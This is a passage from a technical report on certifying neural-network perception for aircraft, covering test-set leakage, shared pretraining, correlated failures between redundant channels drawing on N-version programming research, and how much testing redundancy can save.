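The split removes one cause of an inflated score, but it doesn't make the certification images independent of each other. They come from nine flights, averaging 388 images each. If errors within a flight have a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,488 images are equivalent to about 88 independent ones by the formula above. At a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to 18. The study doesn't report the correlation.

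*Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026), a study of self-driving networks, handles the same problem by resampling whole drives instead of single scenes when calculating confidence intervals. A certifier could ask for the same with whole flights, though nine flights would give very wide intervals. Even if none of the nine had a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be 28% of flights. The aviation study estimates the failure probability from simulated approaches, and does not try to use the certification set to demonstrate the required rate of one failure in 10,000 approaches.

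### Training on every runway the aircraft will use

The study's "healthy overfitting" is to the runways at all 65 airports where Xwing's cargo airline operates, plus alternates for diversions. Data from these runways make up 80% of the development data, and the rest come from other airports. The certification images come from the same operation, so the network has already trained on every runway in its test. The split meets grade 2 for recording sessions but intentionally not for places.

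Whether this is leakage depends on what the aircraft will encounter. *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026), an audit of learned flight models for very small drones, relies on the principle that the unit held out for testing should resemble the unit the system will face in future. It is concerned with performance on new flight recordings, so it holds out whole recordings, and it does not claim that every random split is invalid. If Xwing's aircraft land only on listed runways, they will face new landings but hardly ever new runways, so holding out landings is the right choice.

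The test measures performance on a new approach to a familiar runway. It cannot support a claim about an unlisted runway, and it is weak evidence about a listed runway that has changed since the training flights, for example through a moved threshold or a partial closure. Unless each of the nine certification flights made many landings, they also reached only a fraction of the 65 airports, so the score is an average over a few familiar runways.

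Driving research suggests how much a network's score can depend on having trained near the test locations. Poh and colleagues examined NAVSIMv1, a standard benchmark for networks that plan a car's path, and found that 89.6% of its test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene. They drew a new split whose training and test scenes share almost no places (0.2% overlap), trained networks on each split, and compared them on 7,941 scenes that were in neither training set. The three networks that use cameras or other sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower, out of 100, after training on the new split. A baseline with no sensors, which cannot recognise a place, scored 1.5 points lower.

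The loss occurs mainly where the original training data included a drive through the same spot. DiffusionDrive, the network with the largest gap, lost 6.9 points at those places and 0.7 elsewhere, which is hard to explain unless it memorized the locations. Its average score fell mainly because more scenes scored zero. The share of such scenes rose from 5.4% to 10.6%, while the remaining scenes got only slightly worse.

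An earlier study by Löwens and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They removed Pittsburgh from the training data and saw no drop in performance for one network, on a benchmark that partly uses artificially re-rendered scenes. When Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment on recorded scenes with two other networks, both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other cities. It is still unclear whether the effect persists in re-rendered scenes. Recorded scenes are the closer comparison for a runway detector tested on recorded flights.

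Networks trained on the original split also predicted the shape of roads that no camera could see, almost as accurately as roads in plain view. Similarly, a runway detector might place the corners of a snow-covered runway correctly by recognising the hangars beside it. This would usually help, but the certification score would then partly measure how well the network had memorised each airport, and the network would make errors if a runway's threshold were moved. A certificate based on such a test ought to list the runways it covers, and each added runway or major change to a runway would need new images and a new test.

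### Who collects and holds the certification set

*Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki et al., 2023), an earlier proposal from Xwing, sets a stricter ideal, in which an independent party collects and constructs the certification set. At minimum, the images must come from separate flights, and a reviewer must be able to verify that none of them were used in training. The ideal is grade 3, and the minimum is grade 1 plus the part of grade 2 that concerns sessions.

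Their own trial did not meet this ideal. They split labelled images from their flight tests into 724 for training and 379 for testing, and did not report whether the two sets came from separate flights. They intended the trial to demonstrate record-keeping and stated that the network was not meant for certification.

The runway-landing study proposes an intermediate arrangement. An internal certification team, or engineers whom the FAA has authorised to act for it, controls each data-collection campaign. They keep some of the images for certification and release the rest to the developers, who never see the certification images. The certification set therefore has a separate custodian but not separate collectors, since the same campaigns, and presumably the same cameras, supply both datasets. The study also doesn't call for different labelling contractors.

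Even if the certification team withholds its images from developers, test results can reveal information about them. Under the study's procedure, developers submit a network, and the certification team runs it and returns the results "for approval or further developments". Suppose the developers submit 20 networks, each with a true accuracy of 90%, to be tested on a certification set equivalent to 88 independent images. If the networks' errors are unrelated, the best one will score about 95% by luck. By choosing that network for its score, the developers tune their choice to the certification set.

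The study partly accounts for this problem. Its search through simulated approaches finds specific conditions in which the network fails, and the access policy should bar those examples from retraining. The certification team may describe the failures to developers only in general terms. Even a general description influences development, however, and Gariel and colleagues expect developers to add new data to both the training and test sets as they find weaknesses. Holding back part of the data from every campaign would let the team judge the final network on images from the latest campaign, which no earlier version was trained or tested on, though the study doesn't spell out this solution.

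### Four cases that test the definitions

The sign reader's two simulators model the same airports, so their datasets fail grade 2 for places even though they share no image. This overlap would be a serious fault between a training set and a test set, but it matters less between two channels, because both networks can be trained on the same airport without making the same mistake there. It does matter if the error comes from the airport data. If both simulators took their sign positions from one public database, for example, a misplaced sign would appear in both datasets. A certifier would therefore have to ask each simulator's maker where its airport data came from.

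Suppose instead that one simulator produces both datasets from different random seeds. Every image is new, and a statistician could rightly call the samples i.i.d. But if the simulator displaces every label box by a few pixels, as the group's first image generator did, every dataset it produces will contain that error. The two datasets are independent only *given* the simulator. Testing with fresh seeds therefore gives a valid estimate of how a network performs in that simulator, but almost no protection against errors the simulator causes.

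Two teams of annotators who never meet will also make the same displaced-threshold mistake if they follow the same labelling instructions. Using separate people satisfies grade 3 and catches accidental errors, but not a faulty rule. Automatic labels have the same weakness. Gariel and colleagues placed their first boxes around other aircraft using radar and the aircraft's broadcast positions, and they note that the quality depends on how well the cameras are calibrated. A misaligned camera could shift the boxes in both the training and test images. For two channels, different people could write the two sets of instructions from the same requirement, and both teams could then label a common sample. Disagreements would expose the ambiguous points, but an error in the requirement would still affect both sets.

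In the last case, both datasets are written to the same list of conditions. Dmitriev and colleagues apply a single list of data requirements to the sign reader's datasets. The list covers four kinds of weather (fair, rain, snow and fog) and four times of day (morning, afternoon, dawn and dusk), but not night. Both networks can therefore be trained on datasets that satisfy every item but contain no signs under floodlights. Separate lists would not be a good remedy, because both channels have to work in the same conditions, and a channel whose list omitted fog would fail in fog. The datasets in any redundant system will thus have some common origin, so full grade 4 cannot be achieved. Gaps in the shared list have to be found by reviewing the list itself.

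### Shared pretraining

Developers usually take a vision network already trained on a large public dataset and adapt it to their own task, which is called fine-tuning, instead of training one from random weights. The runway detector's backbone, the large part of the network that turns an image into features, was pretrained on the public image dataset ImageNet. Its keypoint detector, which finds the runway corners, started from weights trained on COCO, another public dataset. Gariel and colleagues also started their aircraft detector from weights trained on COCO.

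If both channels of a redundant system start this way, their aviation images may be entirely separate even though the networks learned most of their edge, texture and shape features from the same pictures. It seems consistent to count the pretraining images as part of each channel's data, in which case the two channels fail even grade 1.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) shows why this matters with a short argument. Take one image, and let *q* be the probability that a network fine-tuned from backbone *B* gets it wrong. The value of *q* varies from one backbone to another. Suppose the fine-tuning of the two networks is independent once the backbone is fixed. Then the probability that both are wrong is

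- E[*q*]² if each network has its own independently trained backbone;
- E[*q*²] if they share one.

The second quantity is never smaller than the first, and the difference between them is exactly the variance of *q*. Suppose that one backbone in 100 has a blind spot that makes an error on this image 90% likely, and that with the other 99 the chance is 0.1%. A single network then errs with a probability of about 1%. Two networks with separate backbones both err about 0.01% of the time, while two that share a backbone both err about 0.81% of the time, or 81 times as often. Repeating only the fine-tuning generally can't repair a blind spot that the backbone creates, however many new images are used.

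The best direct measurements come from medicine. In *Different Models, Shared Failures*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested 11 pretrained backbones on five tasks, such as outlining polyps or brain tumours. They froze each backbone and trained a small output layer for it four times, with different random seeds. They correlated the networks' scores case by case. Pairs with the same backbone, together with a few pairs from two versions of one release, had average correlations of 0.87 to 0.96, depending on the task. All other pairs averaged 0.23 to 0.68.

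Similar architecture could not explain the difference. Five backbones of the same architectural class but with different pretraining correlated at only 0.24 to 0.78, compared with at least 0.96 for networks that shared one of those backbones.

These figures probably overstate the problem for a system like the runway detector. Two networks with the same frozen backbone have nearly all their weights in common, whereas fine-tuning can change those weights. On the tasks where Choi and colleagues tried fine-tuning, it narrowed the gap in correlation between pairs that shared a backbone and pairs that didn't. However, the correlation between networks with different backbones sometimes rose, so a narrower gap did not always mean more independent failures. All their networks also learned each task from the same medical images, so the experiment isolates the effect of the backbone and doesn't show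 what separate fine-tuning data would add.

Dmitriev and colleagues name two backbones for the sign reader, ResNet-50 and DarkNet-19, but do not say which weights training started from. If both backbones were pretrained on the same public images, they would share a source of data even though their weights differed.

The runway-landing study recommends tracing open-source pretrained models as carefully as a developer's own data. EASA's guidance on external data is looser, since an applicant may treat a later stage of the pipeline as the origin if it explains how the supplier managed the data up to that point. This concession is practical for a single network, but with two channels it could allow both records to begin just after their histories diverge, so a reviewer comparing them would not see the history they share.

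## Whether separate data produce separate failures

The case for giving each channel its own dataset is a short argument:

1. Two networks that learn from the same data can learn the same error from it.
2. Separate datasets remove this cause of shared errors.
3. The networks therefore fail independently.

The sign reader's displaced label boxes support the first step of the argument. The second step is only partly true, because two datasets usually have some common origin. Even if a developer removed every shared cause of error from the data, the conclusion wouldn't follow. When the sun is setting just behind a sign, for example, glare can hide the lettering and most of the colour. Two networks trained on images with nothing in common could both miss this sign, because the picture contains too little information for any network to read it. The argument also needs the premise that no input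 is hard for both channels.

Software engineers made the same argument about separately written programs in the 1970s and 1980s. Their findings are useful here because two teams of programmers working without contact are the closest equivalent in conventional software to two networks with separate datasets.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other. The programs run side by side, and a voter or a comparison determines how their outputs are used. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the first proposal to 1978 and says people are experimenting with the method again now that language models can write many versions of a program cheaply. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*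 (1986) describes an early use in the Airbus A310, where two programs ran the slat and flap controls. If their outputs differed by more than a threshold, the system disconnected after a set delay and the crew relied on backup procedures. The sign reader's monitor works in much the same way.

Advocates of the method assumed that separately written programs fail independently. To test this, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine each write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification, which had been debugged in an earlier experiment, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to count as finished. The tests were different for each program, because a common set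 would have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random tests and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two tests eight programs failed at once. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

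Some pairs of programs failed together much more often than one would expect from the total. One program from Virginia failed on 323 tests, and one program from California also failed on every one of those tests. If their failures were independent, the expected number of joint failures would be less than one.

Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification. One common fault came from a gap in the programmers' knowledge of geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0° or 180°, and more than one student forgot the 180° case. This made one program fail on 231 tests and another on 37, and the first program failed on all 37 of those. Two versions can also contain the same mistake and rarely fail together, if different inputs trigger it. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which goes wrong in borderline cases when the arithmetic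 has limited precision. The fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but only eight tests made more than one of them fail.

The result annoyed some supporters of N-version programming, and Knight and Leveson later answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had already been fairly careful about the result's limits. The experiment covered one small application, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees, although the most experienced real-time programmer among them also wrote a program that shared several faults with others. They also did not conclude that redundancy is useless. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), reports that groups of three programs deciding by majority were on average ten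 times as reliable as single programs in the same experiment, although some groups did worse than some individual programs.

Aviation adopted the method cautiously. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the civil software guidelines of 1992 let a manufacturer offer dissimilar programs in place of some other assurance, but only if it demonstrated the specific benefit. Airbus used dissimilar software in the A320, A330 and A340 without relying on it for certification. Boeing decided against it for the 777, because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that catch errors in requirements. Under the 1992 guidelines, the sign reader's developers would have to show how much safety the second network adds, not just how it differs from the first.

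### Why versions built apart still fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why such results are to be expected. They considered a program picked at random from all those that people might write for a given task, and defined θ(*x*) as the chance that it fails on input *x*. For a neural network, the population is all the networks a developer might have ended up with, given the images they might have collected and the random weights from which training starts. θ(*x*) then measures how hard the image *x* is.

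Two developers who have no contact at all pick their versions independently. On a particular input *x*, both versions therefore fail with probability θ(*x*)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in operation gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E θ)² + Var θ

The first term is the probability of joint failure if the versions failed independently. The second is the variance of difficulty across inputs. Unless practically every input is equally hard, this variance is positive, and even versions developed as independently as a manager could enforce will fail together more often than the first term alone would give.

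Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 expected if they were independent. Neither coin affects the other, but both land tails together more often because they share the same condition.

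High reliability doesn't remove the problem, because the formula depends on how much θ varies as well as how low it is. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average version fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and most inputs are easy for every version. If the versions failed independently, a majority vote among five would bring the failure probability below 10⁻⁹, but it takes 17 versions because some inputs are harder than others.

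A small extension of the formula shows what separate datasets contribute. Let *q*(*x*, *D*) be the chance that a network trained on dataset *D* is wrong on *x*, so that θ(*x*) is the average of *q* over all the datasets the developer might have collected. If two networks learn from the same *D* but are otherwise independent, then

P(both fail) = (E θ)² + Var θ + E[Var_D *q*]

The last term is the variance of *q* between datasets, averaged over the inputs. The displaced boxes contribute to it, as does every other chance peculiarity of a particular dataset. A shared pretrained backbone adds a similar term. Separate datasets completely remove the last term but leave Var θ unchanged, so how much they protect depends on the relative size of these two terms, which has to be measured.

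### An example with low sun

Suppose that the sun is low and in view in 1% of a camera's images. A network is wrong on 20% of those images and on 0.05% of the rest, which makes its overall error rate 0.25%. Two such networks, trained on entirely separate data, are both wrong with probability

0.99 × 0.0005² + 0.01 × 0.2² = 4.0 × 10⁻⁴

If the errors were independent, the probability of both networks failing on the same image would be 0.0025² ≈ 6.2 × 10⁻⁶. The true probability is about 64 times higher, and almost all of it comes from the 1% of images with low sun. The error correlation ρ in this example is 0.16, which many people would call weak.

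The two networks need not find the same images hard, however. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let each version come from its own development method, with its own difficulty function:

P(both fail) = E θ₁ × E θ₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

A covariance replaces the variance. It is positive if the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs, negative if each tends to be strong where the other is weak, and zero if, for example, one channel is equally good on all inputs, however uneven the other may be. The missing premise is, more exactly, that difficulty for one channel is uncorrelated with difficulty for the other. The channels can then fail independently even if some inputs are hard for both.

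Now suppose the second channel is wrong on 1% of low-sun images instead of 20%. Alternatively, suppose its error rate is 20% in fog, which also makes up 1% of images, and is no higher in low sun than in ordinary scenes.

| Second channel | Its own error rate | Both wrong, if independent | Both wrong, in fact | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak in low sun, like the first | 0.25% | 6.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 64 |
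| Only 1% wrong in low sun | 0.06% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 14 |
| Weak in fog instead | 0.25% | 6.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.36 |

Joint failures are 20 times rarer in the second row than in the first, although the second channel is only about four times as reliable. In the third row, the second channel is no more reliable than in the first row, yet joint failures are almost 180 times rarer, and the two channels fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

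A developer could aim for this by giving both channels enough images of every condition and then adding thousands of extra low-sun images to one dataset and thousands of extra foggy ones to the other. The theory recommends this kind of deliberate difference, but under the sign reader's requirement RSC-A4 the datasets need only be separate. Two teams that each collect representative data from the same specification will probably both end up with few images of the same rare conditions, and their networks will be weak in the same places.

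Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real project. They also caution that a second method that is very different from the first but much less reliable can produce more joint failures than using the first method twice. Their formulas describe averages over all the pairs a developer might have built, so the developer has to measure the particular pair, which may be better or worse than average. Even measurement doesn't help much at the failure rates that life-critical systems require. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at those rates.

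### What happened when networks had separate images

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated...*, measured the effect of separate data directly. They trained pairs of small networks on two public datasets: EMNIST, which has greyscale images of handwritten letters in 26 classes, and CIFAR10, which has small colour photographs of animals and machines in ten. They varied whether the two networks in a pair trained on the same images or on disjoint halves, whether the second network had an extra convolutional layer, and whether both used the same rules for setting the random starting weights. They ran each of the eight combinations ten times.

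Using disjoint images lowered ρ from 0.71 to 0.58 for the letters and from 0.73 to 0.65 for the photographs, while changing the architecture or starting weights moved it by at most 0.01. Statistical tests rejected independence in every combination, even when the networks shared no images, architecture or starting weights.

This looks like modest support for separate datasets, but the error rates complicate it. If both networks have error rate *p*, then

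P(both wrong) = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

The table applies this formula to the published averages, with the combination that shared everything set against the one that shared nothing.

| Task | Shared by the two networks | Error rate of one network | ρ | Both wrong, if independent | Both wrong, from ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Everything | 8.8% | 0.71 | 0.8% | 6.5% |
| Letters | Nothing | 10.4% | 0.58 | 1.1% | 6.5% |
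| Photographs | Everything | 27.7% | 0.73 | 7.7% | 22% |
| Photographs | Nothing | 33.7% | 0.65 | 11% | 26% |

Joint failures remained as frequent as before for the letters and became more frequent for the photographs. The correlation fell because each network made additional errors that the other often didn't share. A monitor would catch many of these additional errors, with some loss of availability, but at least as many misclassified images as before would get past both networks. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the variance of θ for the letters is about 0.054, five times the independent term, and accounts for most of the joint failures. This is plausible for handwriting, because a lower-case l and a capital I can be the same stroke, and no training set would enable a network to determine which one the writer meant.

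The comparison probably understates the benefit of separate data. Gottschalk and colleagues write that every network learned from half of the training images, so that no arrangement had an advantage. The accuracies don't fit this. A network's accuracy can't depend on what its partner trained on, yet the average for the photographs fell by six percentage points when the halves were disjoint. The networks with disjoint data seem to have had fewer images each. If so, the experiment represents a developer who splits one collection between two channels, and a developer who pays for a second full collection should get better results than those in the table.

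Gottschalk and colleagues also sorted the test images into eight equal groups by how undecided the two networks were. Even for networks that shared nothing, ρ was 1.0 to two digits in the two most confident groups of letters and 0.27 in the least confident group. For the photographs, it ranged from 0.99 down to 0.23. So when the networks were confident, an error by one was nearly always an error by both. This is a problem for a design that accepts only high-confidence detections, as the sign reader does, because the errors that pass the threshold tend to be ones that a comparison can't catch. Some of the confident errors may be due to wrong labels in the test sets, since good networks that classify a mislabelled image correctly are all counted as wrong, but the experiment doesn't show how many.

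These networks are tiny by current standards, with two or three convolutional layers, and the images are no larger than 32 × 32 pixels. Their error rates are far above what a certifier would accept. However, Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, also found a high proportion of shared errors in much more accurate networks. They trained two versions of a convolutional network, which differed in numerical precision, on the same 60,000 handwritten digits. On 10,000 test images, one was wrong on 42 and the other on 49. They gave the same wrong digit for 21 images. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 0.2 images. Comparing the two outputs would therefore have missed half of the better network's errors, even though there were nine possible wrong digits for each image.

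Doran and Reif also paired the better of those two with a fully connected network, a much simpler design that was wrong on 160 images. The two agreed on a wrong digit 19 times, so the number of undetected errors hardly changed. The correlation looks much lower (at least 0.23, against at least 0.46 for the convolutional pair) only because the simpler network made so many more errors of its own. A developer who reports ρ should therefore also report the joint failure rate.

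They also tried separate data, training two copies of a network on 30,000 digits each and adding their outputs. The best combination classified 99.57% of the test images correctly, compared with 99.58% for a single network of the same type trained on all 60,000 digits. They did not count how often the two networks made the same error.

### Larger models and detectors

More recent measurements cover a wider range of models, though mostly with shared data. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained several kinds of model on the same 2,000 photographs from CIFAR10. Two convolutional networks made highly correlated errors, but their errors correlated only weakly with those of models built on different principles, such as random forests, which combine many decision trees. The paper uses a different correlation coefficient, so its values can't be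 compared directly with ρ. Architecture can therefore matter if the change is large enough. One extra layer is a small change, and the sign reader's two detectors are both convolutional networks, so they are more like each other than either is like a random forest. However, radically different models are usually much worse at recognising images, so Littlewood and colleagues' warning about a weak second version applies to them.

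Li and colleagues fine-tuned eight large language models on the same set of financial news and found correlated errors across most of them, which they attribute to the models' similar architecture. But the models also shared their fine-tuning examples and probably much of their pretraining text, and the experiment can't separate these causes. The same doubt applies to Choi and colleagues' medical imaging networks, whose scores stayed correlated even when their backbones differed.

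In a further experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the same set of pretrained image networks on four unrelated tasks. They found that a pretrained network that led to a high error rate on one task tended to do so on the others. This correlation between average error rates shows that some pretrained networks are better starting points than others, but not whether two networks fail on the same image.

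Counting shared errors takes some care with object detectors, because one image may contain several objects and a detector can be right about only some of them. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes a measure equal to 1 minus the proportion of inferences that all the detectors get wrong, calculated for each test image and averaged over the test set. This is the proportion of cases in which at least one detector is right, which is the best that any method of combining them could achieve. The sign reader's monitor can't reach that limit, because it blocks the output whenever the networks disagree.

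The newer work extends the finding of correlated errors to larger models and other tasks. But none of these experiments gave two detectors separately collected images and then counted the objects that both missed, which is the measurement a certifier of the sign reader would want.

### Training networks to make different errors

Developers can try to train networks to fail independently if they don't already do so. Gottschalk and colleagues added a term to the loss that penalises one network for giving the same wrong answer as the other. A weight λ sets how much this term counts relative to ordinary accuracy.

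With λ around 7.5, ρ for the letters fell to about 0.5. The accuracy of the two networks' combined answer, obtained by adding their class probabilities, rose by almost one percentage point from about 93.5%. Larger values of λ pushed ρ below 0.3, but at λ = 200 the average accuracy of the networks had dropped from 91% to about 72%. Two networks that are each wrong 28% of the time would both be wrong on 7.8% of images even if ρ were zero, whereas the original two were both wrong on only about 6.5%. Bringing the networks closer to independence therefore made the pair less safe. In a similar trial with five networks, the largest λ left one of them with 39% accuracy. Gottschalk and colleagues also tried a loss that penalises the correlation itself, which achieved negative correlations but improved the combined result even less.

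Another drawback for certification is that the penalty compares the two networks' outputs for the same image during training, so they must train together on shared data. A developer would have to give up the separate datasets, and probably the separate teams, for a moderate reduction in correlation.

### The case for different sensors

Giving the channels different views of the scene is more promising. Gottschalk and colleagues tested a toy version with three-dimensional models of handwritten digits, where each of five networks was given a flat projection of the digit from a different angle. The average ρ was about 0.25 without special training, compared with 0.67 for five ordinary networks that all received the same letter images.

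The joint results improved too. The separate views made the task harder, so each network was right only 70% to 82% of the time, but at least one of the five was right on 97% of the digits. The five letter networks were each right about 91% of the time, and at least one of them was right on 96%. Training the five views for decorrelation did not help further. The networks' failures were still not independent, as expected when some digits are badly drawn from every angle.

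A camera and a radar differ far more than two projections of one object do. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of direct sunlight, which can blind a camera while a radar keeps measuring distances. The paper treats independence between sensors as a reasonable assumption for isolated environmental conditions like this one. In the low-sun example, a channel whose error rate is the same in all light would have zero covariance with the camera channel, at least with respect to light.

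The same theory applies to the hardware. Littlewood shows in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that redundant physical components also fail together when their environment varies. Deliberately different components can offset this, and in principle can make joint failure less likely than if the components failed independently. But they must react differently to the conditions that matter. Pairing a camera with a laser scanner would protect against low sun, but would help less in heavy snow, which can degrade both at the same time.

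Faults can also enter between the sensors and the decision. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* describes software faults that freeze or delay frames before the system combines them, and calibration faults that shift the measured positions while each sensor still appears healthy. Littlewood and colleagues note that using channels with different physical principles reduces the correlation between physical failures but does not guarantee independence for design faults in the processing. Anyone who claims that the correlation between those design faults is low needs positive evidence.

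Some tasks leave little choice of sensor. A radar can detect a sign, but it can't distinguish a red sign from a yellow one or read the lettering. For the sign reader, a useful second channel might instead compare the aircraft's position with an airport map that lists the "do not enter" signs. Low sun would not affect this channel, but it would fail when the map is out of date or the position is wrong. Neither of these has much to do with how the sign looks to a camera.

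Networks that use different sensors still need separate labels. If annotators draw boxes on the camera images and a program transfers those boxes to the radar data, both networks will learn from any misplaced box.

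## How much testing redundancy can save

Redundancy appeals to developers partly because it seems to make very low failure rates testable. If a system fails only when two channels fail together, each channel can have a much higher failure rate than the system, and showing that a channel meets this looser limit takes far fewer tests. The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the channels' errors.

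The running example is a system that must be shown, with 95% confidence, to fail in no more than one use in 100,000 (10⁻⁵). A "use" is one occasion on which the aircraft relies on the system's output, such as one approach to a "do not enter" sign.

### Testing the whole system

If a system fails with probability *p* per use, and the tests are independent, the chance that it passes *N* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*N*, or about e^(−*pN*). Once this chance is down to α, a tester who has seen *N* passes can reject a failure probability of *p* or more with confidence 1 − α. Solving for *N* gives

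*N* ≥ −ln(α)/*p*

For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is 3.00, so the example needs about 300,000 tests with no failures. Allowing one failure raises the number to about 474,000.

A system that only just meets the target, with a true failure probability of exactly 10⁻⁵, has only a 5% chance of passing this test. A system with a tenth of that failure probability has a 74% chance.

### Testing the channels one at a time

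For two channels with the same small error rate *p*_sub, the earlier formula for joint failures simplifies to

*p*_system ≈ ρ·*p*_sub + *p*_sub²

Gottschalk and colleagues use this formula to work out how much testing redundancy saves. The tester finds the largest *p*_sub that keeps *p*_system within the target, then tests each channel against that limit. Either of the two results could mislead, so each test gets half of the permitted doubt, which keeps the chance that at least one misleads to 5% or less:

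*N* per channel ≥ −ln(α/2)/*p*_sub

If the channels are independent, *p*_sub can be as high as √10⁻⁵, or 0.32%. Since −ln(0.025) is 3.69, each channel then needs about 1,170 tests.

| ρ | Highest error rate allowed per channel | Failure-free tests per channel | Total on separate test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32% | 1,170 | 2,300 |
| 0.01 | 0.092% | 4,000 | 8,100 |
| 0.16 (the low-sun example) | 0.0062% | 59,000 | 118,000 |
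| 0.58 (letters, separate images) | 0.0017% | 214,000 | 428,000 |
| Direct test of the system | Not applicable | Not applicable | 300,000 |

A correlation of 0.01 more than triples the testing required. Above about 0.41, two separate test campaigns require more testing than the direct test. It would then be better to run 300,000 tests on one channel and ignore the other, since two channels can't both be wrong more often than the better one is wrong alone.

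The last two values of ρ come from networks with much higher error rates than the table allows. Nobody knows whether the correlation would stay the same as the networks improved, so those rows illustrate the arithmetic and aren't predictions of how much testing a real system would need.

The small test in the first row also rejects many good pairs. Suppose two independent channels are each wrong once in 1,000 uses, which makes the pair ten times better than the target. Each channel has a 31% chance of passing 1,170 tests without an error, so both pass only 10% of the time. Allowing up to five errors per channel raises the pair's chance of passing to 69%, but each channel then needs about 3,700 tests. That is still a large saving if the channels are independent.

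### The estimate for self-driving cars

Gottschalk and colleagues applied the direct test to a car's perception system, starting from German road deaths in 2019. They acknowledge that they chose several of the factors by rough judgement.

| Step | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Distance per fatal accident with human drivers | 250 million km | 2.5 billion km |
| Distance between labelled frames | 10 m | 1 m |
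| Frames per fatal accident | 25 billion | 2.5 trillion |
| Factor for confidence, −ln(α) | 3.0 (95%) | 9.2 (99.99%) |
| Extra safety expected of a machine | 10 times | 100 times |
| Perception's share of the permitted risk | One half | One tenth |
| Frames needed without a failure | 1.5 trillion | 23,000 trillion |

Even in the best case, labelling the frames would cost 1.16 trillion euros, about a third of Germany's economic output that year.

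The best-case requirement falls to 52 million frames with two independent channels and 1.5 million with three. If two channels have a correlation of ρ = 0.01, it is 37 billion frames. At the lowest price per label considered, the two-channel test would cost about 40 million euros with independent channels and about 29 billion at ρ = 0.01.

### What counts as one test

The figure of 52 million frames depends on whether failures are counted per kilometre or per frame. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate the saving from a failure probability per kilometre, then apply it to frames, with 100 frames per kilometre in the best case. In effect, they count a joint failure whenever both channels fail somewhere in the same kilometre. If both channels have to fail on the same frame, the formula gives 5.2 million frames.

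Dividing each test into *m* smaller ones reduces the data needed for two independent channels by a factor of √*m*, but provides no new information about the networks. The reduction comes entirely from assuming that the channels fail independently in each smaller test, which there is less reason to believe. A complete use of the system is therefore a safer unit of testing than a single frame.

The formulas also assume that test cases are drawn independently from the operating conditions, but consecutive video frames are not independent. At ten images a second, the sign reader processes 300,000 images in a little over eight hours. If those images come in runs of 400, and errors within a run have a correlation of 0.1, they are equivalent to only about 7,300 independent images. Gottschalk and colleagues space their frames 1 to 10 metres apart for this reason and assume that little correlation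 remains after 10 metres. That assumption may be reasonable for a pedestrian who steps into view, but low sun or a dirty lens can last for the whole journey.

Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that a system's inputs usually change gradually, so once they enter a region where the software fails, they tend to stay there for a while. Failures then occur in clusters, separated by long periods without failures.

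A tester who can't rule this out gains less from a clean record. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, count each decision by a vehicle's classifier as one test, not each camera sample, but they regard even successive decisions as only roughly independent. They calculate the lowest confidence consistent with what an assessor believes beforehand, including some doubt about independence. As failure-free tests accumulate, this confidence first rises and then falls, eventually to zero. A good system would produce a very long clean run, but an unreliable system could also produce one if its failures are clustered and conditions stay benign. This is a worst case, and the decline comes late if the assessor has little doubt about independence. More frames from the same few flights can't remove that doubt,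 but tests spread over many flights, airports and seasons give some evidence against clustering.

### Proving that the correlation is low

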